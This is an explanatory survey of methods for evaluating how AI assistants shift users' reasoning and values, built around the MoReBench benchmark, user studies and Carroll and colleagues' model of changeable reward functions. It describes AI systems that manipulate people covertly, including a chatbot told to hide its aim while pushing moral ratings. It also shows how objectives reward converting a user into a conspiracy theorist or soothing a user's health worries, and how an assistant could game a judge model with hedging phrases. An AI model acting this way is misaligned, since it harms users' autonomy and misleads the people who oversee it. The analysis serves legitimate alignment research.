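Before release, developers can test an assistant on invented dilemmas. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral scenarios in which a model either advises someone or acts on its own. Experts in moral philosophy, 53 in all, wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, such as noticing everyone affected or explaining a trade-off, and a second expert reviewed the criteria for each scenario. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, so a response gains points for meeting desirable criteria and loses points for meeting undesirable ones.

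A rubric for reasoning shouldn't reward one conclusion over another. *MoReBench* tested this by having experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant. Thirty cases could be too few to detect a small bias, but the test is worth copying. An evaluator could write two equally careful conversations, one in which the worker moves home and one in which the worker keeps the job, and check whether the judge gives them similar scores.

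The benchmark's check on its judge was also more thorough than the one in *Who's in Charge?*. Two experts independently marked whether each response met each criterion. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team then tested candidate judges against 7,176 of these marks and reported each judge's worst result across three models and two types of scenario. The best judge scored 77.5 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms. The team chose a judge that scored 76.3 and cost about an eightieth as much.

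The 14 models tested, all from 2025, satisfied 81.1% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those for weighing considerations logically. Their scores barely correlated with their results on tests of mathematics, coding or general reasoning, so an evaluator can't assume that a model good at mathematics also reasons well about a person's duties to their parents.

However, *MoReBench* scores only the model's reasoning, not the user's. A model could weigh every consideration in the worker's dilemma, and the worker could still skip to the last line and do what the model recommends. The worker might also learn a lot from arguing with a bad answer.

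### Testing the person's reasoning

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three recent experiments by Shaw and Nave, with 1,372 participants, which suggest that people often let an AI system's answer replace their own thinking. Participants could consult an AI assistant while solving puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. They did better with accurate advice than with no assistant, and worse with faulty advice. Consulting the assistant also made them more confident, even when it had led them to a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own judgement.

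*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people became less willing to admit ignorance even when the AI's advice was wrong. However, the questions were about small visual details in films and the AI was almost always wrong, so the effect may differ with a more reliable system. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), generative AI reduced how much mathematical knowledge students retained. The paper contrasts this with calculators and spreadsheets, which take over a narrow task and leave the reasoning to the student.

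AI can also help people learn. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a review, cites a study in which practice questions written by a language model raised quiz accuracy from 73% to 89%. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) presents a questionnaire that measures how critically people think when they use these systems. People with higher scores checked AI statements more often in a fact-checking task and reflected more deeply when they wrote about the ethics of using AI. Giving people the questionnaire before and after several months of using an assistant might show whether those habits had weakened.

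These studies mostly tested knowledge, puzzles and fact-checking, which have right answers. The question of what the worker owes a parent may have no single right answer, so an evaluator has to test how the worker reasons without grading the conclusion. Four tests seem practical.

**Can the person give their reasons?** The evaluator asks the worker, who can't see the transcript, why being there for the parent now matters more to them than promotion. If the worker can only repeat the assistant's phrases, they may not have thought it through. But articulate people can give reasons that played no part in their decision, so it helps to also test whether they can tell good reasons from bad ones. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) offers a suitable design, in which students received eight AI suggestions about their writing, four sound and four flawed. One group of 65 had to justify each decision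 to accept or reject a suggestion, while another 65 decided without giving a justification. An evaluator could do the same with eight arguments for moving home, and measure how much more often people accept the sound arguments than the flawed ones.

The evaluator should ask about the decision and the reasons separately. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people a values questionnaire and then showed them three AI advisers. The most common choice of whom to ask for advice, at 40%, was the adviser that reasoned from the participants' values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. The worker could likewise accept the assistant's advice while rejecting its reasons, or share its reasons and still decide to stay in the job.

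**Can they state the best opposing case?** The worker makes the strongest argument they can for putting the career first, and someone who holds that view judges whether it is fair. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tried a similar idea on 214 people reviewing AI-written plans and drafts. Some prompts got them to examine assumptions or ask "what if", while the control group just clicked a button to proceed. Such prompts may improve people's reasoning, so the assistant shouldn't get the credit if the worker first considers the opposing case because the evaluator asked for it. An evaluator who wants to compare these prompts with ordinary use should give them to a separate group.

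**Does the view survive disclosure of the assistant's aim?** In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from an AI system with a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, the interface named the system's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the system's objective than the beliefs of people who saw no disclosures. These disclosures came while people were still forming a view, but an evaluator would usually tell them afterwards, when the view may be harder to shift. Some people may also abandon a well-supported view because they have learned to distrust its source. Giving the same warning to people who talked to an honest assistant would show how much of the effect comes from general distrust.

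One test is whether the view changes when a false premise is corrected. The evaluator tells the worker that the stories of parents who died alone were invented, then asks again how much family matters. If the stories were the worker's main reason, the view should weaken. If it doesn't, the worker may have found better reasons, perhaps from weekends spent at the parent's house, or may be holding on to a belief that has lost its support. To tell which, the evaluator has to ask the worker for their reasons.

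All four tests need a baseline, because many people can't explain or defend values they learned from their parents or friends. If the worker does no worse than people who changed their minds after talking to a sibling, a poor result is weak evidence against the assistant.

### How scores can mislead

A judge that reads only the conversation may not notice what the assistant left out. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used a chatbot that was told to act as a polite, evidence-based ethics coach with a "neutral position", and to push people's moral ratings in a set direction without revealing that aim. Its messages could easily pass a rubric that checks for insults, threats or false claims. An evaluator can reduce this risk by listing in advance what a fair adviser would mention, such as the cost of a career break and the strain on carers, and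 then scoring omissions. Comparing what the assistant tells people who start from opposite positions also helps. In that study the chatbot had to push low ratings up and high ratings down, which no single conversation would reveal.

Judges can also respond to wording more than substance. In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues used a judge model to decide whether individual replies supported disempowerment. The judge sometimes scored identical advice differently depending on whether the assistant had added something like "but you know best". It also gave different scores to some replies with no apparent difference between them. An assistant trained against such a judge could learn to add the phrase while still giving the same verdicts.

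The same words can mean different things in different cultures. "A good son would be there" may be a guilt trip in one family and an ordinary reminder of duty in another. The human check on the main judge in *Who's in Charge?* covered only English conversations, so its accuracy in other languages is unknown. Evaluators can also test whether raters' own values affect how they read a message. Park and colleagues had 42 people identify the decision and the value behind each of their advisers' replies. They required the accuracy of people who shared the value to be within five percentage points of the accuracy of people who didn't. An evaluator could run a similar check with raters from different countries or religious backgrounds. If the groups disagree about whether a message is manipulative, the evaluator should report each group's scores separately, because an average would hide the disagreement.

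User approval did not solve these problems in this study, because it tended to be higher when a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. In the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, Sharma and colleagues found above-average approval for conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion. Approval was also above average where users had actually adopted false beliefs, which suggests that they hadn't noticed. It was well below average for actual value and action distortion, but the rubrics for those include regret as a sign, so low approval is expected. The ratings came only from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Some may have just wanted a verdict, and whether an assistant should give them one is partly a moral question.

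These ratings matter because developers often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, on 360 invented conversations designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering answers. Selecting the replies that the model scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering answers. A developer who wants fewer of them would probably have to train for that directly.

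## Setting an outcome standard

Developers who train an assistant on approval ratings already use a kind of outcome standard, because they reward whatever pleases users. An evaluator who wants a better standard needs a set of values by which to judge where a person has ended up. Choosing those values is difficult because the AI's influence may have changed the ones the person would use to judge the result.

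The evaluator could judge the worker's case by any of six standards. Moving home is a loss by the values the worker held before the first conversation, when the career came first, but a success by the values they hold three months later. A third standard is the values they hold during the influence, which the evaluator could track by asking every evening how they feel about that day's conversation. A fourth is the values the worker would have had without the assistant, which requires a baseline. The evaluator could also ask what an idealised worker with all the facts and plenty of time to reflect would think. Or they could set the worker's opinions aside and check the result against a list of things that are good for anyone, such as health, friendship and knowledge.

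### A model in which values can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) puts most of these candidates into one mathematical model and works out what an AI system would do if it pursued each of them perfectly. This is a good way to test a standard, because a system that pursues it perfectly will also exploit its faults.

The model extends the Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices. An ordinary Markov decision process has states of the world, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function never changes. In a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, it can. A DR-MDP has five parts, $\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$:

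- $S$ is the set of states of the outside world, such as whether the worker has resigned.
- $\Theta$ is the set of states of mind the person could be in, and each $\theta$ is one of them.
- $A$ is the set of actions open to the AI system, including doing nothing.
- $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the current ones and the action.
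- $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the score that a person in state of mind $\theta$ would give to a step.

The same person can therefore score the same action differently at different times. A state of mind includes anything that affects the scores, such as beliefs and moods as well as values. Carroll and colleagues doubt that someone who has just eaten breakfast and doesn't want another has really changed their preferences, but they think it would be very hard to separate all such factors in practice. An evaluator who wants to measure value change still has to try to separate values from the other factors.

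A policy is a rule for choosing actions. If one policy is best according to every state of mind the person could reach, the choice is easy. Otherwise, the model alone doesn't determine what the system should do, and someone has to decide which states' scores count.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide. In four of them, the system maximises the expected total score over $H$ steps, and the only difference is which version of the person does the scoring. With $r_t(\theta)$ as shorthand for the score that a person in state of mind $\theta$ gives to step $t$, the four totals are:

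- **Real-time reward:** $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_t)$. The person at each moment scores that moment.
- **Initial reward:** $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_0)$. The person at the start scores everything.
- **Final reward:** $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_H)$. The person at the end looks back and scores everything.
- **Privileged reward:** $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta^*)$. One version that somebody has chosen as correct, $\theta^*$, scores everything.

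Three other objectives are meant to limit the system's influence on the person's values. The natural shifts reward scores each step by the values the person would have had at that time if the system had done nothing. The constrained real-time reward uses real-time scores but allows only policies under which the person's values develop exactly as they would have without the system. The myopic reward considers only the next step.

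The eighth is a unanimity rule called ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the total score that a person in state of mind $\theta$ would expect to give policy $\pi$, and let $\pi_{noop}$ be the policy of always doing nothing. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{noop}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

Every version of the person that the system could bring about must consider the policy at least as good as inaction. From the policies that pass, the system must choose a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version and at least as good for all the rest.

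### Bob and the conspiracy content

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. The content makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state of mind. Original Bob never wants to see such content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. Conspiracist Bob always wants it. The appendix gives these scores for a second story with identical mathematics:

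| | System does nothing | System shows the content |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracist Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system acts three times and Bob starts as his original self. If it shows the content every time, original Bob scores the first step at −100. By the second step he is a conspiracy theorist, so he scores the second and third steps at 100 each, for a real-time total of 100. If the system does nothing, original Bob scores each step at 10, for a total of 30. The total real-time reward is therefore higher when the system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

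Final reward favours it by more. Conspiracist Bob looks back and approves of all three steps, including the one he hated at the time.

| Objective | Show the content three times | Do nothing three times | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | Show the content |
| Final reward | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | Show the content |
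| Initial reward, starting as original Bob | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | Do nothing |
| Initial reward, starting as conspiracist Bob | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Show the content |

Mixing the two actions doesn't beat the better plan in any row, but the number of steps can change the verdict. Showing the content puts the system 110 points behind doing nothing at the first step, then gains it 90 points at every later step. Over two steps, showing the content has a real-time total of 0, against 20 for doing nothing, but by the third step it has the higher total. An evaluator who follows Bob for longer will therefore find the conversion more attractive.

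Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and the change from one to the other can't be undone. If the person's average score after the change can be higher than the best average available without it, real-time reward will favour the change over a long enough period, however much the person dislikes it beforehand. Short periods are also unsafe, because an evaluator that looks only at the next click will favour clickbait and miss the later loss of users' trust in the recommendations.

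Some existing training methods come close to these objectives. Recommender systems that optimise long-term engagement learn from clicks, which reflect the user's state of mind at the time, as in real-time reward. Chatbot developers often ask people to compare finished replies, so the raters judge each reply after it has affected them, as in final reward. Carroll and colleagues stress that these matches depend on simplifying assumptions.

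Adding scores from different versions of Bob also assumes that they use the same scale. If original Bob knew how the scores were added, he might report −1,000, and conspiracist Bob could then raise his own scores in reply. Another example in the appendix shows a worse problem with real-time reward. A person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before being influenced, and scores them at 25 and 20 afterwards. Both versions of the person prefer inaction, but over three steps the best real-time plan influences the person twice and scores 45, while leaving them alone scores 15. The system gains by moving the person into a state of mind in which they score both options higher.

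### Judging by earlier values

Initial reward protects the original Bob, but it would trap him if he had started as a conspiracy theorist. The system would keep showing him conspiracy content, and if he somehow recovered, it would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every month might not help, because a locked-in Bob would keep saying he wants more. Carroll and colleagues also describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and initially approves of his unhealthy thought patterns. A chatbot that serves Charlie's initial values could encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

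People's earlier values may not be settled enough to serve as a standard. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks which answers an AI system should follow when people's moral judgements shift over time. Later answers deserve priority if they reflect fuller deliberation over the information. If people still haven't formed a stable view, the paper recommends collecting more of their judgements before choosing any as the target. The worker may never have thought about what they owe a parent before the first conversation, in which case "the career comes first" was closer to a habit than a considered position.

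*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models lock-in across a population where everyone has a personal assistant. A point $V$ represents a user's values, and a point $M$ represents the assistant's estimate of them. At each step, the assistant moves the user's values towards its estimate by $\alpha(M - V)$, and the estimate moves towards the user's values by $\lambda(V - M)$. Users also learn from experience, which moves them towards whatever values suit their circumstances.

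Suppose those circumstances change at a steady rate, and leave out social influence and random variation. The model's equations then imply that the assistant multiplies the user's lag behind events by

$$1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the assistant updates slowly, with $\lambda$ at 0.1, the lag is six times as long as it would be without the assistant, but only twice as long if $\lambda$ is 0.5. For example, a worker whose parent's health is failing could adapt late because the assistant keeps appealing to the priorities the worker described in the first week. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a user and an assistant who have both fallen behind will go on agreeing with each other, because people in their model use an assistant more when it matches their values.

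The model assumes that some set of values is best suited to the conditions of the time, and scores people by how close their values are to it. Tomašev and colleagues say that this isn't an ethical claim, because resisting a change in society can be a moral duty. The result is still a good reason not to treat every departure from someone's earlier values as damage.

### Derek the poet

Initial reward can also change the values it is meant to serve. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition. An AI assistant could motivate him to, but once he became a poet, he would hate it.

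The ambitious Derek wants to be a poet, so an assistant maximising initial reward would push him into poetry and keep him there. Once he is living as a poet, he would score each step at −10. The assistant has served his original values but turned him into someone who rejects them. Carroll and colleagues show that maximising initial reward can make a person's later life arbitrarily bad by the standards they hold by then.

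Under final reward, the assistant keeps encouraging Derek to write until the last step, then stops, apparently so that he is ambitious again in time to look at his career and approve. A score that depends on approval at one moment gives the system a reason to influence what the person values at that moment.

The table shows the best plan for Bob and Derek under all eight objectives.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob, starting as his original self | Derek, starting as ambitious |
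|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Convert him | Encourage poetry, then stop at the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the system | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
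| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the system doesn't alter their values | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each with a veto | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

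Natural shifts reward, which uses the values people would have had without the system, looks like the fairest of these standards, and it detects changes that satisfaction scores miss. Nora Ammann's post *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* describes a hypothetical assistant that makes someone easy to satisfy by narrowing their tastes until they always ask for a burger and fries. The diner may be content, but by the more varied tastes they would otherwise have had, this is a loss. A researcher who helped to develop the standard explains in the comments that it stops a system from driving people into states that their uninfluenced selves would condemn. However, it may also prevent good changes that wouldn't have happened without the system. Derek's case shows another weakness, because he would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so the values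 he would otherwise have had also favour making him a poet.

### What unanimity costs

Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave both men alone. Constrained real-time reward forbids any change to a person's values, including changes they would be grateful for. ParetoUD allows some influence, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. As a cook, Taylor would prefer cooking, and as a teacher, teaching, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career. ParetoUD also doesn't add up scores from different versions of a person, so the scores don't need a common scale.

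Under this rule, original Bob has a veto. He gives three steps of inaction 30 points and would deduct 110 for every step at which the system showed him the content. Any plan that includes the content therefore fails, however much conspiracist Bob would enjoy it.

Inaction always passes the test, because the test uses inaction as its baseline. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations, which makes it a poor guide for systems that can't avoid influencing people. The worker's case supports this objection, because the initial version of the worker, who cared most about their career, could veto even honest conversations that were likely to end with them turning down promotions. Every version of a person that the system could produce also has a veto, including a fanatical version that only brainwashing could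 create. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very conservative. They suggest that if a system has no unambiguously good actions available, its developers should consider whether to build it at all.

### The same numbers with another story

Bob's scores come from a story about Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. If the trainer nudges her, she becomes energised and then scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. The actions have the same effects as in Bob's case, so every objective recommends the equivalent plan for both people. Many readers will think the system should leave Bob alone but may nudge Diana.

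Bob could instead start as a convinced conspiracy theorist who hates it when the system shows him evidence against the theory, but is glad of the evidence once it has persuaded him. With the same scores, initial reward and ParetoUD would now protect his belief in the theory, while real-time and final reward would favour showing him the evidence. This version is plausible. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months.

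Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics of a case may not be enough to identify the right behaviour. A general rule that uses only scores, actions and transitions can't treat Bob and Diana differently, so if they deserve different treatment, it will be wrong about one of them. Someone could reply that they deserve the same treatment because Diana has a right to be left on her couch, and Carroll and colleagues take this seriously, since nudging her may be paternalistic. But anyone who gives this reply must also explain why the system shouldn't show evidence to the Bob who starts as a conspiracy theorist.

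A better reply is that the model leaves out whatever distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's. Carroll and colleagues grant this too, but doubt that anyone could elicit and record everything relevant in practice. One difference is in the process, because conspiracy content gives Bob false beliefs and the trainer doesn't deceive Diana. Another is that exercise is good for people and paranoia isn't, which is a judgement about what is worth valuing. An outcome-based criterion that relies only on a person's own values at different times takes account of neither difference. A criterion that uses only people's final values has even less information than the model's objectives, which can use the whole history.

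### Later approval

The simplest outcome standard is whether people are glad afterwards that they changed. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar standard for nudges in 2019. As Carroll and colleagues report it, a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. This standard respects people who learn something from an experience they would have refused in advance.

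But the approval may be a product of the influence. Conspiracist Bob would fully approve of the system that made him a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. A system trained to maximise her satisfaction learns that it can do better by soothing her worries about her health. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt, and she is truly satisfied. Her approval is circular evidence, because the influence produced the standard she uses to judge it. The regret-based rubric from Sharma and colleagues has the same problem.

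People may also not realise that a system caused a change in what they do. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that an AI system that used context about the participants changed their decisions, but it detected no difference in how favourably they rated the system. The participants did report feeling more influenced, so asking people whether a system influenced them may reveal influence that asking whether they liked it would miss. The experiment concerned decisions rather than values, so it can't show whether people would notice a slower change in what they care about.

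Regret is usually better evidence than approval. If the assistant has spent three months encouraging the worker to put family first and the worker still wishes it hadn't, the encouragement is unlikely to have produced that judgement. Regret doesn't prove wrongdoing, though, because people can also regret where honest advice led them.

### Repairing the approval test

Richard Pettigrew pointed out that Paul and Sunstein's test fails when a nudge manipulates people into new preferences, and proposed that people should have to approve of the nudge both before and after it. This would protect Bob and Alice. Carroll and colleagues describe their unanimity requirement as a generalisation of Pettigrew's condition. Both have the drawback that tired Diana would never get her nudge, and the worker could never come to care about something they had dismissed at the start.

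Pettigrew's earlier theory of how people should choose when their values will change is less strict. It takes a weighted average of the values of a person's past, present and future selves. In a simple version for Bob, the self at each of the three steps scores the whole sequence. If the system shows the content every time, original Bob, who exists for one step, scores the sequence −300, and conspiracist Bob, who exists for two, scores it 300 each time. With equal weights the average is 100, against 30 for doing nothing, so conversion again scores higher. Doing nothing scores higher only if original Bob gets more than 45% of the weight. Carroll and colleagues consider the theory a significant step forward but note that it is unclear how to choose the weights in practice. Equal weights also favour converting people early, because the converted self then exists for longer.

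Kanwal and Tran keep later approval as one of five constraints on a system that tries to improve people's well-being. Their approval test measures how dissatisfied people are, by the values they hold at the end, with everything that has happened. On its own it would pass Bob's conversion, so the other constraints have to prevent the circularity:

- **Inner coherence.** The system may not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
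- **Bounded influence.** The evaluator compares the person's expected preferences with a baseline at every step. No single difference may exceed one limit, and the differences added together may not exceed another.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The system may not increase the factual errors in beliefs that shape a person's preferences.
- **Empowerment.** When the system is unsure what a person wants, it should keep their options open.

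The epistemic integrity constraint can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because the conspiracy content gives Bob false beliefs, while a nudge to exercise needn't mislead Diana. It would also rule out the invented stories of parents who died alone. But it applies only to matters of fact, so a guilt trip without false claims could pass, and the worker's later approval would then count in the guilt trip's favour. Bounded influence might rule out that guilt trip, but it measures only the size of a change. Three months of honest conversation could exceed the limit while a small, manipulative push stayed under it.

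Kanwal and Tran don't specify the limits and say that choosing them involves moral judgement. They also recognise that no intervention is a poor baseline for someone whose existing path leads through addiction or violence. For a tutoring system, they suggest comparing its influence with that of a human tutor. Evaluators could similarly compare the influence on the worker with that of a good friend or a counsellor.

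The repair works largely because it adds process-based requirements. A rule against spreading false beliefs concerns how the system changes someone's values, even though an evaluator can check it by testing what the person believes at the end. An evaluator could add another such requirement by telling the worker how the assistant had tried to persuade them before asking whether they approve, because, as Franklin and colleagues note, people can welcome a result and still object to the method. Kanwal and Tran also mention requiring approval over a period instead of at a single moment, which would make the trick in Derek's case more difficult.

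### Idealised selves and lists of goods

An evaluator could avoid the circularity by asking someone the system hasn't influenced, such as a better version of the same person. The philosopher Roderick Firth proposed judging things as an ideal observer would. Richard Brandt described this observer as "fully informed and vividly imaginative, impartial, in a calm frame of mind". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested in 2004 that AI systems should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. In the model's terms, both proposals choose a privileged $\theta^*$.

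This standard works well in Bob's case, because a fully informed Bob wouldn't believe the conspiracy theory. However, Carroll and colleagues point out that people can't reach such idealised states of mind, and that inferring them from actual behaviour would require a correct model of every human bias. Franklin and colleagues object more fundamentally that describing the ideal self requires someone to decide that full information, calm and plenty of time improve a person's judgement, and that this decision already reflects preferences about which of one's own preferences should take priority. A worker who trusts what they feel at the parent's bedside more than what they conclude at a desk would describe a different ideal self.

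The result may also depend on which version of the worker the evaluator idealises. The worker as they were before the conversations could become a well-informed person who still puts career first, while the worker three months later could become one who puts family first. If so, an idealised self is only partly independent of the influence. It is most useful for judging changes that depend on a mistake, because the evaluator can correct the mistake and consider whether the worker would still hold the new value.

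Objective list theories of well-being hold that some things are good for people regardless of their state of mind, even if they don't want them. Kanwal and Tran include such goods in their model of a person's true well-being, which covers both satisfied preferences and "objective dimensions of human flourishing". They don't say what these dimensions are, and they accept that a system could only estimate this well-being imperfectly.

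A list of goods has clear advantages in the hardest cases. If the worker has given up job, friends and health, that is a bad outcome under a list that includes friendship and health, even if the worker insists that they are content. Alice's diet would also count against her assistant. A system can't improve its score by changing what people approve of, although it could by promoting whichever goods are easiest to measure.

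The list helps much less with the worker's original question. Achievement at work and closeness to a parent would both probably be on it, but it doesn't include their relative weights. Any set of weights would raise the questions of who chose it and whether reasonable people could choose differently. An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by using a short list to set a minimum. The evaluator would flag users who lose their health, their friends or their grasp of the facts, but wouldn't rank the ways of life above that minimum.

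## Measuring where values end up, and whether process scores predict it

Whichever outcome standard evaluators choose, they have to find out where people's values ended up and how much the assistant contributed. That takes experiments with many people, which are slow and expensive compared with having a judge model score the messages. Evaluators could skip most of these experiments if process scores reliably predicted changes in values, but so far there is little evidence that they do.

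### Designing the study

A study of value change needs five steps:

1. Measure each person's values before they use the assistant, more than once if possible.
2. Assign people at random to the assistant or to a baseline, such as a search engine or an assistant that gives balanced advice.
3. Let them use it as they normally would, and record how often the relevant topics come up.
4. Measure their values when the period ends and again months later, including those of people who stopped using the assistant.
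5. Compare the groups as originally assigned, however much each person used the assistant.

Random assignment makes the two groups similar, on average, in other things that could change people's values, such as an ailing parent, a demanding employer or a quarrel with a sibling. The difference between the groups therefore estimates the assistant's effect. The last step protects this comparison. If the evaluator dropped everyone who gave up after a week, the people left in the assistant's group might be the ones who liked what it told them.

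*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is a good model for the procedure. The researchers recruited registered voters in three US states, who used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began. They then sorted 3,160 of these voters into blocks of 20 people with similar attitudes, trust in the chatbot and habits of use, and randomised within each block. About 81% of each group answered the final survey, so differences in dropout are unlikely to explain the results. They also preregistered their analysis plan and listed six departures from it.

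Measuring people beforehand makes a study more sensitive. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $d$ standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, a study with two equal groups needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16(1 - r^2)}{d^2}$$

people in each, where $r$ is the correlation between people's earlier and later answers. For an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, that means 1,600 people per group without an earlier measurement, but only about 580 with one that correlates at 0.8.

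The questions also have to measure values, so they should include cases the conversations never covered, such as the colleague who missed a funeral for a client meeting. Ratings of importance are less reliable because the worker may come to use "very important" differently over three months. To help with this, the evaluator could ask questions that force a trade-off, such as how much pay the worker would give up for one more free evening a week, and compare the answers.

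### Other explanations for a change

People's values can change without AI, so the control group has to answer the same questions at the same times as the people who use the assistant.

Regression to the mean is easier to miss. Someone who rates an act as extremely immoral may hold that view firmly, or may have been in a harsh mood that morning. On a second rating the mood will usually have passed, so extreme ratings tend to move towards the average even if nobody has changed their mind. If first and second ratings have the same average $\mu$ and the same spread, and correlate at $r$, the expected second rating is approximately

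$$E[X_2 \mid X_1] = \mu + r(X_1 - \mu).$$

With an average rating of 6 and a correlation of 0.8 between the two ratings, acts that people first rated 8 will average 7.6 the second time, and acts they first rated 3 will average 3.6. An evaluator who selects people with extreme views and gives them an assistant will therefore see their views become more moderate on average, even if the assistant has no effect.

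Participants may also guess the aim of the study and try to help the researchers or resist them. Evaluators can place the questions they care about among unrelated ones, and ask at the end what people thought the study was about. Participants' beliefs about the source matter too. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. A short message describing the model as biased against the participant's side made ChatGPT less persuasive.

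Finally, many changes fade, so a two-week follow-up can't show which ones will last. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o on people's political opinions remained a month later. In the later experiments against expert human persuaders, only about 15% of the effect remained after five to ten months.

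Long follow-ups raise an ethical problem when the assistant has misled people on purpose. Researchers should tell participants the truth promptly, but then they cannot observe how long the deception would have lasted. They can avoid this problem by studying assistants that people already use, or by testing honest ones.

### Moral judgements after five minutes

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by Yue Teng and colleagues, comes closest to testing an effect on values. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people with an average age of 23 rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5.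 In the other four, it discussed neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated each act again straight afterwards, and 47 did so once more about two weeks later.

| Conversation | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed towards a more lenient view | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
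| Neutral topic | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The stricter group is smaller because many participants gave no rating below 5. Its effect sizes were very large, with a Cohen's $d$ (the change measured in standard deviations) of 1.58 right after the conversation and 2.27 two weeks later, although the abstract gives the second figure as 2.07. The figures for leniency were 0.83 and 1.05. The raw changes look more modest, as the chatbot's push for leniency moved ratings by about half a point on a nine-point scale.

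Since the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the midpoint, regression to the mean would look like successful persuasion. The stable average for neutral conversations doesn't rule out regression to the mean, because it combines high and low ratings whose movements can cancel each other. The study's overall "persuasion index" has the same fault, because it counts movement towards the midpoint from either side as success in the moral conversations but counts only upward movement as positive in the neutral ones.

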